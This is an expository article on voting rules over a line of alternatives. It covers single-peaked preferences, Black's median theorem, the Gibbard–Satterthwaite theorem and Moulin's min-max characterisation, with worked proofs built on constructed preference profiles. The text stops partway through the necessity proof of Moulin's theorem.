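# Voting rules on a line of alternatives: necessary and sufficient conditions, and proofs by constructed preference profiles

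## Background: voting on a line and what an "if and only if" theorem must prove

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision. Its best-known results include an impossibility theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s. If voters can rank three or more options in any order, a voting procedure that can elect every option either follows a single voter or sometimes gives someone a reason to misreport their preferences. This problem disappears if the options lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite. For this setting, Duncan Black showed in 1948 how well the median voter's favourite does, and in 1980 Hervé Moulin listed the procedures that nobody can manipulate. Moulin's theorem and its successors state that a procedure has certain good properties if and only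 if it has a certain form.

### Rankings with one peak

*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) uses two typical examples of voting on a line, a tax rate and a thermostat setting. Suppose three housemates vote on a thermostat with ten settings, from 16 to 25 degrees. Each setting is an *alternative*. Alternatives are numbered 1 to m from left to right, so here 1 is the coldest setting and m = 10. Voters are numbered 1 to n. Every voter ranks all the alternatives without ties, and voter i's first choice is their *peak*, p_i. A *profile* is a list with one ranking for each voter.

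A ranking is *single-peaked* if, on each side of the peak, the voter prefers nearer alternatives to farther ones. Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, write this as follows: voter i prefers x to y whenever y < x ≤ p_i or p_i ≤ x < y. A housemate whose favourite temperature is 20 degrees must then prefer 19 to 18, and 21 to 23. The definition does not restrict comparisons across the peak, so she may rank 18 and 21 in either order, even though 21 is closer to 20.

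Three alternatives have six possible rankings, and four of these are single-peaked. Written from best to worst they are:

- 1, 2, 3
- 2, 1, 3
- 2, 3, 1
- 3, 2, 1

The two missing rankings, 1, 3, 2 and 3, 1, 2, both put the middle alternative last. On a line of any length, a single-peaked ranking must put one of the ends last, so we can build every such ranking from the bottom up. We remove the left or right end of the line as the worst alternative, then an end of what remains as the next worst, and continue until only the peak is left. *Biprofile Deviation Logic* (2026) uses this procedure to count the single-peaked rankings. The procedure involves m − 1 choices between left and right, and different choices give different rankings, so there are 2^(m-1) single-peaked rankings of m alternatives. For the thermostat, that is 512 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings.

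A ranking with peak p arises when p − 1 of the strikes fall on the left and m − p on the right. These strikes can be ordered in many ways if p is near the middle (126 for setting 5 of 10), but in only one way if p is 1 or m. A peak at either end of the line therefore determines the voter's whole ranking, which is much of why so many proofs in this field place their voters at the ends.

### Voting rules and the axioms on them

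The *domain* is the set of rankings that voters may hold and report. Unless a theorem states otherwise, it contains all rankings that are single-peaked on one line, which everybody knows in advance. A voter who lies must also report a ranking that is single-peaked on this line. A *voting rule* is a function that picks one alternative for every profile.

A voting rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can get a preferred outcome by reporting a false ranking. Averaging the peaks is not strategy-proof. Suppose the housemates' peaks are 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and the rule elects the average, 21. The housemate who wants 20 can claim to want 17, which lowers the average to 20.

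The rule could instead elect the k-th lowest peak, for some k that the housemates agree on beforehand. With k = 1 they get 18 degrees, with k = 2 they get 20 and with k = 3 they get 25. Every rule of this kind is strategy-proof. If a voter whose peak lies to the left of the outcome x reports a different peak at x or to its left, the k-th lowest peak is still x. If she reports a peak to the right of x, the outcome either stays at x or moves right, away from her true peak. The same argument with left and right swapped covers voters whose peaks lie to the right of x, and a voter whose peak is x has nothing to gain.

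Strategy-proofness is an axiom. *What's in an axiom?* (Endriss and Schmidtlein, 2025) describes an axiom as a property of decision mechanisms that somebody has defended on normative grounds and stated in precise mathematical terms. In this field, the word does not mean a self-evident truth. Four other axioms come up often.

A rule is *anonymous* if swapping rankings among the voters never changes the outcome. The rule that always elects voter 1's peak is strategy-proof but not anonymous.

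A rule is *unanimous* if, whenever all voters share a peak, it elects that peak. A rule that always sets the thermostat to 20 degrees, whatever the voters report, is strategy-proof and anonymous but not unanimous.

A rule is *efficient* if it never picks an alternative when all voters prefer another. Efficiency implies unanimity, and on a line it means that the outcome must lie between the lowest and highest peaks, inclusive. If the outcome lay to the left of every peak, all voters would prefer the lowest peak to it, and if it lay to the right of every peak, all would prefer the highest. If it lies in between, a voter with the lowest peak prefers it to everything further right, and a voter with the highest peak prefers it to everything further left, so no alternative is better for all.

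A rule is *tops-only* if its outcome depends only on the voters' peaks. Electing the k-th lowest peak is tops-only. A majority vote between the two ends of the line, 1 and m, is not, because two housemates who both like 20 degrees best may disagree about whether 16 is worse than 25. With an odd number of voters, so that no ties arise, this vote is strategy-proof and anonymous, but it is a poor way to set a thermostat because it elects 16 or 25 even when all three housemates want 20.

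### The two halves of a characterisation

A characterisation theorem identifies exactly which rule, or family of rules, satisfies a given combination of axioms. Its two halves need separate proofs. *Sufficiency* means that every rule of the stated form satisfies the axioms, and *necessity* means that no other rule does.

An early example, from 1952, concerns a line with only two alternatives. Kenneth May proved that a rule is simple majority voting if and only if it is anonymous, neutral (swapping the names of the alternatives in every ranking swaps them in the outcome) and positively responsive (if an alternative wins or ties and then gains a supporter, it wins outright). May called the axioms the necessary and sufficient conditions, so he used "necessary" and "sufficient" the other way round. Endriss (2017) outlines both halves of the proof in the lecture slides *Characterisation Results*.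 Showing that majority voting satisfies the three axioms takes one line, and the converse takes much longer. Let the number of voters be odd, say five, and suppose that a rule satisfies the axioms but elects alternative 2 when three voters prefer alternative 1 and two prefer 2. If one of the three changes sides, alternative 2 gains a supporter, so by positive responsiveness it still wins. But now two voters prefer 1 and three prefer 2, which is the original situation with the names exchanged, so by anonymity and neutrality 1 must win. This contradiction shows that an alternative with a lead of one vote always wins, and positive responsiveness extends this to every larger lead.

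This asymmetry is typical. An axiom is a claim about all profiles, so a proof of sufficiency takes an arbitrary profile and checks the formula on it. A single profile, or a small group of profiles that the axiom ties together, is enough to show that a rule violates the axiom. One profile can show a violation of unanimity, while strategy-proofness requires two, the truthful one and the one in which a voter lies. Endriss and Schmidtlein call this number the axiom's dimensionality. A proof of necessity must show that every rule outside the stated form violates some axiom, usually by constructing profiles on which it does.

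A profile that serves this purpose is an *adversarial profile*. The phrase follows computer science usage, where a worst case is described as the choice of an imaginary opponent. In *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020), for instance, an adversary controls the voters' true preferences. Economists have used the same device for decades without naming it, and May's profile with a lead of one vote is an example.

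*The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms* (2021) points out that most definitions of violating an axiom rest on worst-case analysis, so a rule violates an axiom if it fails on even one profile, however rare. The 2020 paper relaxes this standard by adding random noise to the preferences an adversary has chosen, and finds that some classic paradoxes may then be a small concern in practice. The rarity of a bad profile doesn't matter for an "if and only if" theorem, because the theorem covers what a rule does on every profile.

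### A small theorem, proved in full

The k-th lowest peak rules are all strategy-proof, anonymous, efficient and tops-only, so these properties do not distinguish them from one another. They differ in whether they satisfy a majority condition.

**Theorem.** Let the number of voters n be odd, and let there be at least two alternatives. Then k = (n+1)/2 if and only if the rule that picks the k-th lowest peak always elects the alternative that a majority of voters ranks first, when there is one.

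*Sufficiency.* Let k = (n+1)/2, so that the rule picks the median peak, and suppose that a majority, meaning at least (n+1)/2 voters, has its peak at x. Then at most (n−1)/2 voters have peaks elsewhere, so at most (n−1)/2 peaks lie to the left of x and at most (n−1)/2 lie to the right. The median peak is in place (n+1)/2 counting from either end, so it must be x.

*Necessity.* Suppose first that k is greater than (n+1)/2. Put (n+1)/2 voters at alternative 1 and the remaining (n−1)/2 at alternative m. In the ordered list of peaks, places 1 to (n+1)/2 hold a 1 and all later places hold an m. The k-th place is a later one, so the rule elects m, although a majority ranks 1 first. Suppose instead that k is less than (n+1)/2. Take the mirror image, with (n+1)/2 voters at m and (n−1)/2 at 1. Now the first (n−1)/2 places hold a 1, the k-th place is among them, and the rule elects 1 although a majority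 ranks m first. ∎

With five voters the whole of the necessity argument fits in a small table.

| Rule | Outcome if the peaks are 1, 1, 1, m, m | Outcome if the peaks are 1, 1, m, m, m |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| k = 3 | 1 | m |
| k = 4 | m | m |
| k = 5 | m | m |
| Alternative that a majority ranks first | 1 | m |

The profile with three voters at 1 rules out k = 4 and k = 5, and its mirror image rules out k = 1 and k = 2, so both are needed. In each profile, every peak is at an end of the line. Moulin's 1980 theorem also relies on profiles of this type.

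Two profiles are enough here because the rules differ only in one whole number. In a larger family, a profile often has to be built for the particular rule it rules out. Moulin's phantom median rules add fixed ballots to the voters' peaks and then take the median. Lederer (2025), in *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain*, observes that the median itself is the only one of these rules that meets the same majority condition. Lederer describes each rule by giving every alternative i a threshold θ_i between 0 and 1. The rule elects the leftmost i for which at least a share θ_i of the voters have peaks at i or to its left. The median corresponds to thresholds of 1/2.

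Suppose that θ_i is below 1/2 for some i other than m. Lederer chooses whole numbers w_1 and w_2 so that w_1/(w_1 + w_2) lies strictly between θ_i and 1/2, and puts w_1 voters at i and w_2 at m. Nobody has a peak to the left of i, so i is the first alternative to reach its threshold and the rule elects it, even though a majority has its peak at m. If θ_i is above 1/2, Lederer chooses the fraction between 1/2 and θ_i instead, and the rule passes over i when it should elect it. For a threshold of 0.4, three voters at i and four at m are enough, while a threshold of 0.49 takes 25 and 26. Thresholds closer to 1/2 require larger electorates, and Lederer can use electorates of any size because the rules must work for all of them.

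Both arguments have a limit in common. They compare rules within a family that somebody has already described, so they do not show that the median is the only voting rule with the majority property, and it isn't. Plurality voting, which elects the alternative with the most first places, has it too. (Plurality is not strategy-proof, even on a line. Let seven voters have three peaks at 1, three at 2 and one at 3, with ties going to the lower number. The rule elects 1, and the voter at 3 can get 2 by pretending to have a peak there.)

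Most theorems in this field have a stronger conclusion, that no voting rule outside the stated form satisfies the axioms. With three voters and three alternatives, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 single-peaked profiles. A voting rule can assign any of three outcomes to each profile, so there are 3^64, or about 3.4 × 10^30, voting rules, and only three of them always pick the k-th lowest peak for some fixed k.

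An arbitrary function does not come with a k or θ_i around which to construct a profile. The proof has to extract parameters from what the rule elects on a few well-chosen profiles, then show that the axioms determine the outcome on all the others. Strategy-proofness limits how the outcome can change from one profile to the next. If voter i changes her ranking and the outcome moves from x to a different alternative y, then her old ranking must put x above y, or she would have gained by reporting the new one. Her new ranking must put y above x, or she would gain by reporting the old one. So whenever both rankings put x and y in the same order, the outcome cannot move from x to y.

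## 1948 to 1979: the median, and why unrestricted preferences fail

### Black's theorem

The economist Duncan Black studied committees that put every motion to a vote against every other, and looked for the motion that wins all its votes. There can be at most one, because two such motions would have to beat each other. Social choice theorists now call it the *Condorcet winner*, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied majority voting in the 18th century.

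**Theorem (Black, 1948).** If n is odd and all rankings are single-peaked on the same line, the median peak is the Condorcet winner.

*Proof.* Let x be the median peak, which is number (n+1)/2 in the ordered list of peaks, and let y be an alternative to its left. Every voter whose peak lies at x or to its right prefers x to y, because y < x ≤ p_i. At least (n+1)/2 voters have such a peak, and they are a majority. The same argument with left and right swapped covers every y to the right of x. ∎

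The proof compares x and y only for voters who have both on the same side of their peak, so it doesn't matter how anyone ranks alternatives on opposite sides of their peak. The shape of a preference curve therefore has no influence on the result as long as the curve has one peak, which Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, lists among the consequences that Black drew.

With an even number of voters there can be a tie. Elkind and colleagues give an example with six voters whose peaks on a line of five alternatives are 1, 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5. Alternatives 2, 3 and 4 tie with one another, although nobody ranks 3 first. Black let the chair break such ties. This amounts to counting the chair's ranking twice, which makes the number of rankings odd, so the theorem applies.

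For odd n, the theorem also yields a full majority ranking. If we remove the Condorcet winner, the remaining alternatives still lie on a line with single-peaked rankings, so they also have a Condorcet winner. Repeating this step ranks all the alternatives. This ranking may differ from every voter's. For example, if three voters rank four alternatives 1, 2, 3, 4; 2, 3, 4, 1; and 3, 2, 1, 4, the majority ranking is 2, 3, 1, 4.

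### Lying to the median, and lying to the mean

The median is one of the k-th lowest peak rules, so it is strategy-proof. A second proof, which Elkind and colleagues give for a single voter, uses majorities and extends to groups. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner when everyone is truthful, and a group of voters who all prefer y to x can make y the Condorcet winner by misreporting. A majority truly prefers x to y. No member of the group belongs to that majority, so the majority's members report the same preferences as before and x still beats y, which contradicts y being the Condorcet winner.

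Black's paper also contains this consequence, for groups as well as individuals, although he assumed at the outset that members vote according to their preferences. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, therefore credits him with showing that the median rule is strategy-proof for odd n.

This argument requires only that a Condorcet winner exists both before and after the lie, so it works on the set of all profiles that have one, whether or not the alternatives lie on a line. Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly later proved that, for odd n, a non-dictatorial rule that can elect every alternative is strategy-proof on that larger set if and only if it elects the Condorcet winner. On a line there are fewer profiles and therefore fewer possible lies, so more rules are strategy-proof, including the rule that elects the lowest peak.

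The mean is not strategy-proof. Suppose a committee sets a budget between 0 and 100 by averaging the peaks its members report, and their true peaks are 30, 40 and 50. The member at 30 can move the outcome from 40 to 30 by reporting 0. The same lie would gain her nothing under the median rule, because the median of 0, 40 and 50 is still 40.

Once one member exaggerates, the others have a reason to do so as well. The member at 50 can report 100, which raises the average to about 46.7, and the member at 40 can then report 20, which brings it back to 40. Now nobody can gain by changing a report, since two members are already reporting the ends of the scale and the third has her preferred outcome. The committee ends up where honest reports would have put it, but all three reports are false, and the member at 40 could choose hers only by knowing the other two.

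### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In 1961 the philosopher Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson suspected that every voting procedure sometimes rewards insincere votes. Salles's *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting* recounts that they stated this in passing in a paper on another question, and that a general proof took more than ten years. Gibbard's *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) proved their conjecture for all significant voting systems in which chance plays no role. His theorem is about *game forms*, which are games without utilities attached to the outcomes. Only a trivial game form can guarantee that, whatever the players' utilities, every player has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. Satterthwaite published his own proof in 1975.

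**Theorem (Gibbard, 1973; Satterthwaite, 1975).** Suppose there are at least three alternatives, the domain contains every ranking, and the voting rule can elect each alternative. Then the rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is *dictatorial*, meaning it always elects the peak of one fixed voter.

Sufficiency is immediate. The dictator gets her favourite by telling the truth, and nobody else has any influence.

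Necessity implies that the median rule fails once voters may hold any ranking. Suppose two voters have peaks at 1 and 2, and a third ranks 3 first, 1 second and 2 last. The median peak is 2, the alternative she likes least. If she claims that her peak is 1, the median becomes 1, which she prefers.

### A proof that raises one alternative, voter by voter

Gibbard relied on Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns rules that produce a ranking for the whole group. *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) instead builds a sequence of preference profiles and tracks the winner from one profile to the next.

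Under a strategy-proof rule, a voter can change the outcome from x to y only by moving y above x in her ranking. So if x wins and voters then change their rankings without moving anything above x, x still wins. Unanimity follows, because the rule elects x at some profile, and x still wins if every voter moves it to the top of her ranking and reorders the other alternatives in any way.

Now take a strategy-proof rule that can elect every alternative, and choose any two alternatives a and b.

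1. Let every voter rank a first and b last, so that a wins. Raise b one place at a time in voter 1's ranking until it is at the top, then do the same for voter 2, and so on. The winner can change only when b passes a, and then only to b. When b is at the top of every ranking it must win, so there is some voter j at whom the winner switches from a to b.

2. Go back to the moment after the switch, when b wins. Move a to the bottom for all voters before j, and to the place just above b for all voters after j. Nobody's comparison of b with anything has changed for the worse, so b still wins. Now let voter j swap her top two alternatives, putting a back above b. The winner is now a or b. If it were b, undoing the moves of a would leave b the winner at the moment just before the switch, when the winner was a. So a wins.

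3. Bring in a third alternative c. Let every voter rank c above b, without lifting anything above a in any ranking. Then a still wins.

4. Let the voters after j swap a and b, so that a is last for them as well. The winner is a or b. It can't be b, because everybody ranks c above b. If b won, c could rise to the top of every ranking without passing b, and b would still win, against unanimity. So a wins.

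5. Now voter j ranks a first, everyone else ranks it last, and it wins. From this profile we can reach any profile in which j ranks a first without lifting anything above a in any ranking. So a wins whenever j ranks it first.

The choice of a was arbitrary, so every alternative has a voter who can impose it in this way. These must all be the same voter, since two different voters could otherwise impose two alternatives at once. That voter is a dictator. ∎

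With only three alternatives, the profiles are as follows.

| Moment in the proof | Voters before j | Voter j | Voters after j | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the switch | b, a, c | a, b, c | a, c, b | a |
| Just after the switch | b, a, c | b, a, c | a, c, b | b |
| After a moves down | b, c, a | a, b, c | c, a, b | a |
| After c rises above b | c, b, a | a, c, b | c, a, b | a |
| After a is last for all but j | c, b, a | a, c, b | c, b, a | a |

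### Where the proof breaks on a line

A single-peaked ranking always puts an end of the line last. The proof begins with b last in every ranking and later moves a to the bottom, so a and b must be the two ends. With three alternatives, this means a = 1, b = 3 and c = 2.

Even then, the proof fails at the first switch, because voter j would have to rank the alternatives 1, 3, 2 just before it and 3, 1, 2 just after it, and single-peakedness excludes both rankings. With single-peaked preferences, a voter who goes from 1, 2, 3 to 3, 2, 1 must also reverse her comparisons with 2, either on the way or all at once, so the outcome can stop at 2.

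The proof that one voter must be a dictator fails for some rules when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose two voters choose among 1, 2 and 3, and the rule elects the median of their two peaks and a fixed 2. If both peaks are 1, the rule elects 1. If voter 1's peak moves to 3, it elects 2, and if voter 2's peak then moves to 3 as well, it elects 3. No single voter moves the outcome from 1 to 3, so there is no voter j for the proof to turn into a dictator. The rule can elect every alternative, and neither voter can gain by lying.

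When a switching voter does exist, the proof fails a little later. Under the median rule with three voters, the outcome jumps from 1 to 3 when the second voter, j, changes from 1, 2, 3 to 3, 2, 1. The last row of the table contains only single-peaked rankings, with 1, 2, 3 for j and 2, 3, 1 for the other two voters. Reny's argument would force alternative 1 to win here, but the median of the peaks 2, 1 and 2 is 2. The argument fails because the chain of profiles it uses to fix this outcome is not available on the line.

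Majorities on a line never cycle, because the same rankings are missing. In Condorcet's example, three voters rank three alternatives 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2. Two of the three prefer 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1, so every alternative loses to another. Each alternative is last exactly once, so however we arrange the three on a line, some voter ranks the middle one last, and that ranking is one of the missing ones.

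Single-peaked preferences also rule out majority cycles on longer lines when the number of voters n is odd. Suppose that x < y < z and that majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Any two majorities share a voter, so some voter prefers z to x and x to y. She ranks y last of the three, which no single-peaked ranking does because y lies between x and z. If the cycle runs the other way, majorities prefer x to z and z to y, and a voter they share again ranks y last.

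### What false reports a voter may make

By the late 1970s, economists knew that the median rule was strategy-proof on a line and that almost no rule was strategy-proof without some such restriction on preferences. Dummett and Farquharson had also found a condition on preferences, more general than single-peakedness, under which majority voting games have a solution. Blin and Satterthwaite (1976), in *Strategy-proofness and single-peakedness*, drew on both lines of work, citing Black, Dummett and Farquharson, and the impossibility theorems.

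Restricting what voters *want* differs from restricting what they may *report*. Black's set-up, which the forum post *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948* reproduces, assumes only that some ordering of the motions makes every member's curve single-peaked. Members vote on pairs of motions, and nobody needs to know the ordering. But false votes can then produce a cycle, and a complete voting rule must still elect something when that happens.

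Suppose the three members of a committee submit full rankings, and the committee elects the Condorcet winner, or keeps the status quo, alternative 3, if there is a cycle. The true rankings are (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 2, 1), so 2 wins. If the third member reports (3, 1, 2) instead, the reports form Condorcet's cycle, and she gets 3, her favourite. The majority argument against lying doesn't apply, because there is no Condorcet winner after the lie.

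If the committee accepts only rankings that are single-peaked on the line 1, 2, 3, it can reject her ballot of 3, 1, 2. It can't do this without knowing the line, because every ranking is single-peaked on some line, and hers is single-peaked on 1, 3, 2. Penn, Patty and Gailmard (2011) proved in *Manipulation and Single‐Peakedness* that when preferences are single-peaked on an unspecified line, any non-dictatorial institution that does not use a line fixed in advance to reach its decision is open to misrepresentation by an individual or a group.

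The median rule avoids the problem because its definition includes the line. It uses only the first choice on each ballot, so even if it accepted every ranking, a voter with single-peaked preferences would gain nothing by reporting a ranking that isn't single-peaked. For rules that use more of the ballot, the choice of permitted reports changes what a theorem proves. Allowing more rankings makes sufficiency harder to prove, because voters have more possible lies, but it makes necessity easier to prove, because the proof can use more profiles. A necessity theorem is therefore stronger when voters may report fewer rankings. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) let each voter report only a peak.

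## 1980: Moulin's theorem and the extreme profiles

If each voter reports only a peak, three voters choosing among three alternatives can submit 27 different lists of peaks. A tops-only rule assigns one of three outcomes to each list, so there are 3^27 such rules, or about 7.6 trillion. Moulin's 1980 theorem implies that exactly 168 of them are strategy-proof. The theorem gives a formula for each one, whose parameters are the outcomes the rule picks when every voter's peak is at one end of the line or the other.

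### The min-max formula

Moulin's formula assigns an alternative β_S to every set S of voters, including the empty set ∅ and the set N of all voters, so a rule for n voters has 2^n of these values. Each β_S is a *fixed ballot*, meaning that it is part of the rule and does not change with the voters' reports.

**Theorem (Moulin, 1980).** Let the domain contain all rankings that are single-peaked on the line. A tops-only voting rule f is strategy-proof if and only if it has fixed ballots β_S, with β_T ≤ β_S whenever T contains S, such that at every profile

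f = min over all S ⊆ N of max{β_S, p_i for i in S}.

The rule is also unanimous if and only if β_∅ = m and β_N = 1.

A rule of this form is a *min-max rule*. For each set S of voters, we take the largest of β_S and the peaks of the voters in S. For the empty set, this is β_∅. The outcome is the smallest of these 2^n numbers.

Each set S of voters limits how far right the outcome can lie, whatever the other voters report. The limit is β_S if everyone in S has a peak at β_S or to its left, and otherwise it is the rightmost peak in S. The outcome is the leftmost of these limits.

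The ordering condition means that adding voters to a set never raises its fixed ballot. It doesn't exclude any rules. If T contains S but β_T is larger than β_S, then T's ceiling is never lower than S's, and, as Weymark points out, we can reduce β_T to β_S without changing any outcome.

Several familiar rules have simple fixed ballots.

| Rule | Fixed ballots |
|---|---|
| Always elect x | β_S = x for every S |
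| Elect voter 1's peak | β_S = 1 if S contains voter 1, otherwise m |
| Elect the k-th lowest peak | β_S = 1 if S has at least k members, otherwise m |
| Two voters, alternatives 1 to 3: elect the median of the two peaks and a fixed 2 | β_∅ = 3, β_1 = β_2 = 2, β_12 = 1 |

Here β_12 is the fixed ballot of the set {1, 2}. The rule in the last row is the one with no switching voter for Reny's proof to turn into a dictator. In that rule and in the k-th lowest peak rules, β_S depends only on how many voters S contains. Weymark proves that the formula then reduces to one of Moulin's phantom median rules, which elect the median of the peaks and some fixed ballots.

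Min-max rules can also give voters unequal power, which some real organisations want. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, mention the Iranian Consortium, a group of oil companies that adopted a voting procedure in 1954 to set Iran's annual output. Each company voted for a level, and its vote was weighted by its fixed share of the total. The Consortium chose the highest level for which companies with at least 70 per cent of the shares had voted for that much or more. In Moulin's formula, β_S is the lowest possible output if the companies in S together hold more than 30 per cent, and the highest possible output otherwise. A company with more than 30 per cent could therefore hold output down to the level it voted for without any allies.

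### Finding the outcome one cutoff at a time

With 30 voters, the formula compares more than a billion sets. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2026) proves a lemma that avoids most of these comparisons and shortens the proof of Moulin's theorem. For any alternative x, let L(x) be the set of voters whose peaks lie at x or to its left.

**Lemma.** The outcome of a min-max rule is at most x if and only if β_L(x) ≤ x.

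*Proof.* The outcome is at most x if and only if some set S imposes a ceiling of at most x. This requires β_S ≤ x, and it requires every voter in S to have a peak at x or to its left, which means that L(x) contains S. If there is such a set, the ordering condition gives β_L(x) ≤ β_S ≤ x. Conversely, if β_L(x) ≤ x, then L(x) is itself such a set. ∎

We find the outcome by starting at x = 1 and moving right until β_L(x) ≤ x first holds. This takes at most m checks, however many voters there are. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, compare the running times of several equivalent formulas. The running time of the min-max kind at least doubles with each extra voter, while that of a formula that tests cutoffs grows only slightly faster than the number of voters, as long as looking up a fixed ballot is quick.

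The unanimity part of the theorem also follows from the lemma. Let β_∅ = m and β_N = 1, and suppose all voters have their peak at x. Then L(x) = N and β_N = 1 ≤ x, so the outcome is at most x. No voter has a peak to the left of x, so L(x−1) = ∅, and β_∅ = m is larger than x−1. The outcome is therefore larger than x−1, so it is x. Conversely, a unanimous rule elects m when all peaks are at m, which requires β_∅ = m, and it elects 1 when all peaks are at 1, which requires β_N = 1.

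When a min-max rule isn't unanimous, its outcomes range from β_N to β_∅. Weymark shows that if all voters share a peak outside this range, the outcome is the end of the range nearer to that peak.

### Sufficiency: exaggeration has no effect

Under the average, a voter can pull the outcome towards her peak by exaggerating. A rule is *uncompromising* if a voter whose peak lies on one side of the outcome cannot change the outcome by reporting any other point on that side or the outcome itself. The term comes from Border and Jordan, although Yu (2026), in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, traces the underlying approach to Moulin.

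**Every min-max rule is uncompromising.** Suppose the outcome is x, voter i's peak is to the left of x, and she reports some q ≤ x instead.

- Her old and new reports are both at most x, so she belongs to L(x) before and after the change. L(x) is therefore the same set as before, and by the lemma the outcome is still at most x.
- She belongs to L(x−1) before the change, and she leaves it only if q = x. So L(x−1) either stays the same or loses a member, and by the ordering condition its fixed ballot does not fall. This ballot was larger than x−1 before, since otherwise the outcome would have been at most x−1. It is still larger than x−1, so the outcome is still at least x.

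The outcome is therefore still x. If her peak lies to the right of x and she reports some q ≥ x, then L(x−1) stays the same, and L(x) either stays the same or gains a member. The fixed ballot of L(x) therefore remains at most x, and the outcome is again x.

**Every uncompromising rule is strategy-proof.** Take a voter with peak p_i, and let x be the outcome when she tells the truth. There are three cases.

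1. *The outcome is her peak.* She already has her favourite, so she can't gain.
2. *The outcome lies to the right of her peak.* She prefers x to everything further right, so a lie can help her only if it moves the outcome left, to some y < x. No report at x or to its left changes the outcome, which leaves reports to the right of x. Suppose that reporting some q > x leads to y. In that profile the reported peak q lies to the right of the outcome y, so changing q to any report at y or to its right leaves the outcome at y. One such report is x. But we already know that if she reports x, the outcome is x, so this is a contradiction.
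3. *The outcome lies to the left of her peak.* The argument is the mirror image of the second case.

This completes the proof that min-max rules are strategy-proof. ∎

The lemma also shows that no group can lie so that all its members gain. Suppose the members of a group G all prefer y to the truthful outcome x, where y lies to the left of x. Each member's peak must then lie to the left of x. If G could obtain y by lying, then by the lemma the voters who report y or less in the false profile would form a set with a fixed ballot of at most y. Everyone in this set has a true peak to the left of x, because the members of G do and all other voters report truthfully. So the true L(x−1) contains this set, and its fixed ballot is also at most y, which is at most x−1. By the lemma the truthful outcome would then be at most x−1, a contradiction. The case where y lies to the right of x is symmetric.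 Moulin observed that his characterisations still hold if we require the rule to resist groups as well as individuals, since every rule that resists individuals also resists groups.

### Necessity, step 1: choosing the ranking that makes a lie pay

To prove necessity, we start with an arbitrary tops-only, strategy-proof rule f. We don't yet have a formula for f, so we can't use the lemma. We first show that f is uncompromising. Jennings and colleagues give the main idea in a few lines.

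Suppose the outcome is x and voter i's peak p_i is to the left of x. If she reports a peak q ≤ x and the outcome changes to y, then some voter can gain by misreporting, wherever y is.

- *y lies to the right of x.* Consider a voter whose true peak is q. Since q ≤ x < y, she prefers x to y, and she can get x by reporting p_i.
- *y lies to the left of x, but not to the left of p_i.* Then p_i ≤ y < x, so voter i prefers y to x, and she can get y by reporting q.
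- *y lies to the left of p_i.* Now x and y are on opposite sides of her peak, and single-peakedness allows her to rank them in either order. We choose her ranking to be p_i, p_i − 1, ..., 1, p_i + 1, ..., m, so that she prefers everything to the left of her peak to everything on its right. The rule is tops-only, so the outcome is still x when she holds this ranking. She prefers y, and she can get it by reporting q.

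All three cases contradict strategy-proofness, so the outcome must remain x. If p_i lies to the right of x, the proof is the mirror image, and the chosen ranking puts everything to the right of the peak above everything to its left. ∎

The profile in the third case is adversarial. We don't need to know what f elects, because for any x and y on opposite sides of the peak we can find a ranking under which the move benefits the voter. The proof uses at most two rankings for each peak, one that favours the left side and one that favours the right, and these coincide if the peak is at an end. That makes 2m − 2 rankings in all, or 18 of the 512 single-peaked rankings of ten thermostat settings.

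If voters must rank alternatives by their distance from the peak, we lose this freedom. Border and Jordan give an example in which every real number is an alternative. The rule elects −1 if no voter's peak is above 0, and +1 otherwise. A voter whose peak is above 0 is closer to +1, and she gets it by telling the truth. A voter whose peak is 0 or less likes −1 at least as much as +1, so she has no reason to report a peak above 0. The rule is therefore strategy-proof for these voters. But it is not uncompromising, because when all peaks are at 0 the outcome is −1, and any voter can move it to +1 by reporting 5. If we allow a voter with peak 0 to prefer +1 to −1, she gains by reporting 5.

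Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, determined all the strategy-proof rules for voters with symmetric preferences. These are Moulin's rules and variants of them that jump at certain points, as Border and Jordan's example does. The jumps can be useful when some alternatives are infeasible, because the rule can skip them.

Border and Jordan show that, with symmetric preferences on the real line, every unanimous, strategy-proof rule is uncompromising. If a voter moves her report away from the outcome and the outcome jumps, the old and new outcomes must be on opposite sides of the report at which the jump happens and equally far from it. Otherwise, a voter whose true peak is close to that report would gain by misreporting. Such a jump eventually leads to an outcome outside the range of the reported peaks, which a unanimous, strategy-proof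 rule never selects.

### Necessity, step 2: reading the rule off its extreme profiles

For each set S of voters, the *extreme profile* of S is the one in which the voters in S have peak 1 and all others have peak m. A peak at an end determines the whole ranking, so there is exactly one such profile for each S. Define β_S as the outcome of f at the extreme profile of S. We have to show that the numbers β_S satisfy the ordering condition and that the min-max formula using them gives the outcome of f at every other profile.

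A voter with peak m always prefers the alternative further to the right. So if a voter changes her report to m, the outcome can't move left. Otherwise, a voter whose true peak is m would gain by making the old report. Similarly, the outcome can't move right if a voter changes her report to 1. To get from the extreme profile of S to that of a set T containing S, we change some voters' reports from m to 1, so β_T ≤ β_S, which is the ordering condition.

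Take any profile and let x be its outcome. Let A be the set of voters with peaks left of x, B the set with peaks at x, and C the set with peaks right of x.

1. Move the voters in A to 1 and those in C to m, one at a time. Each of them stays on the same side of x, and f is uncompromising, so the outcome is x throughout.
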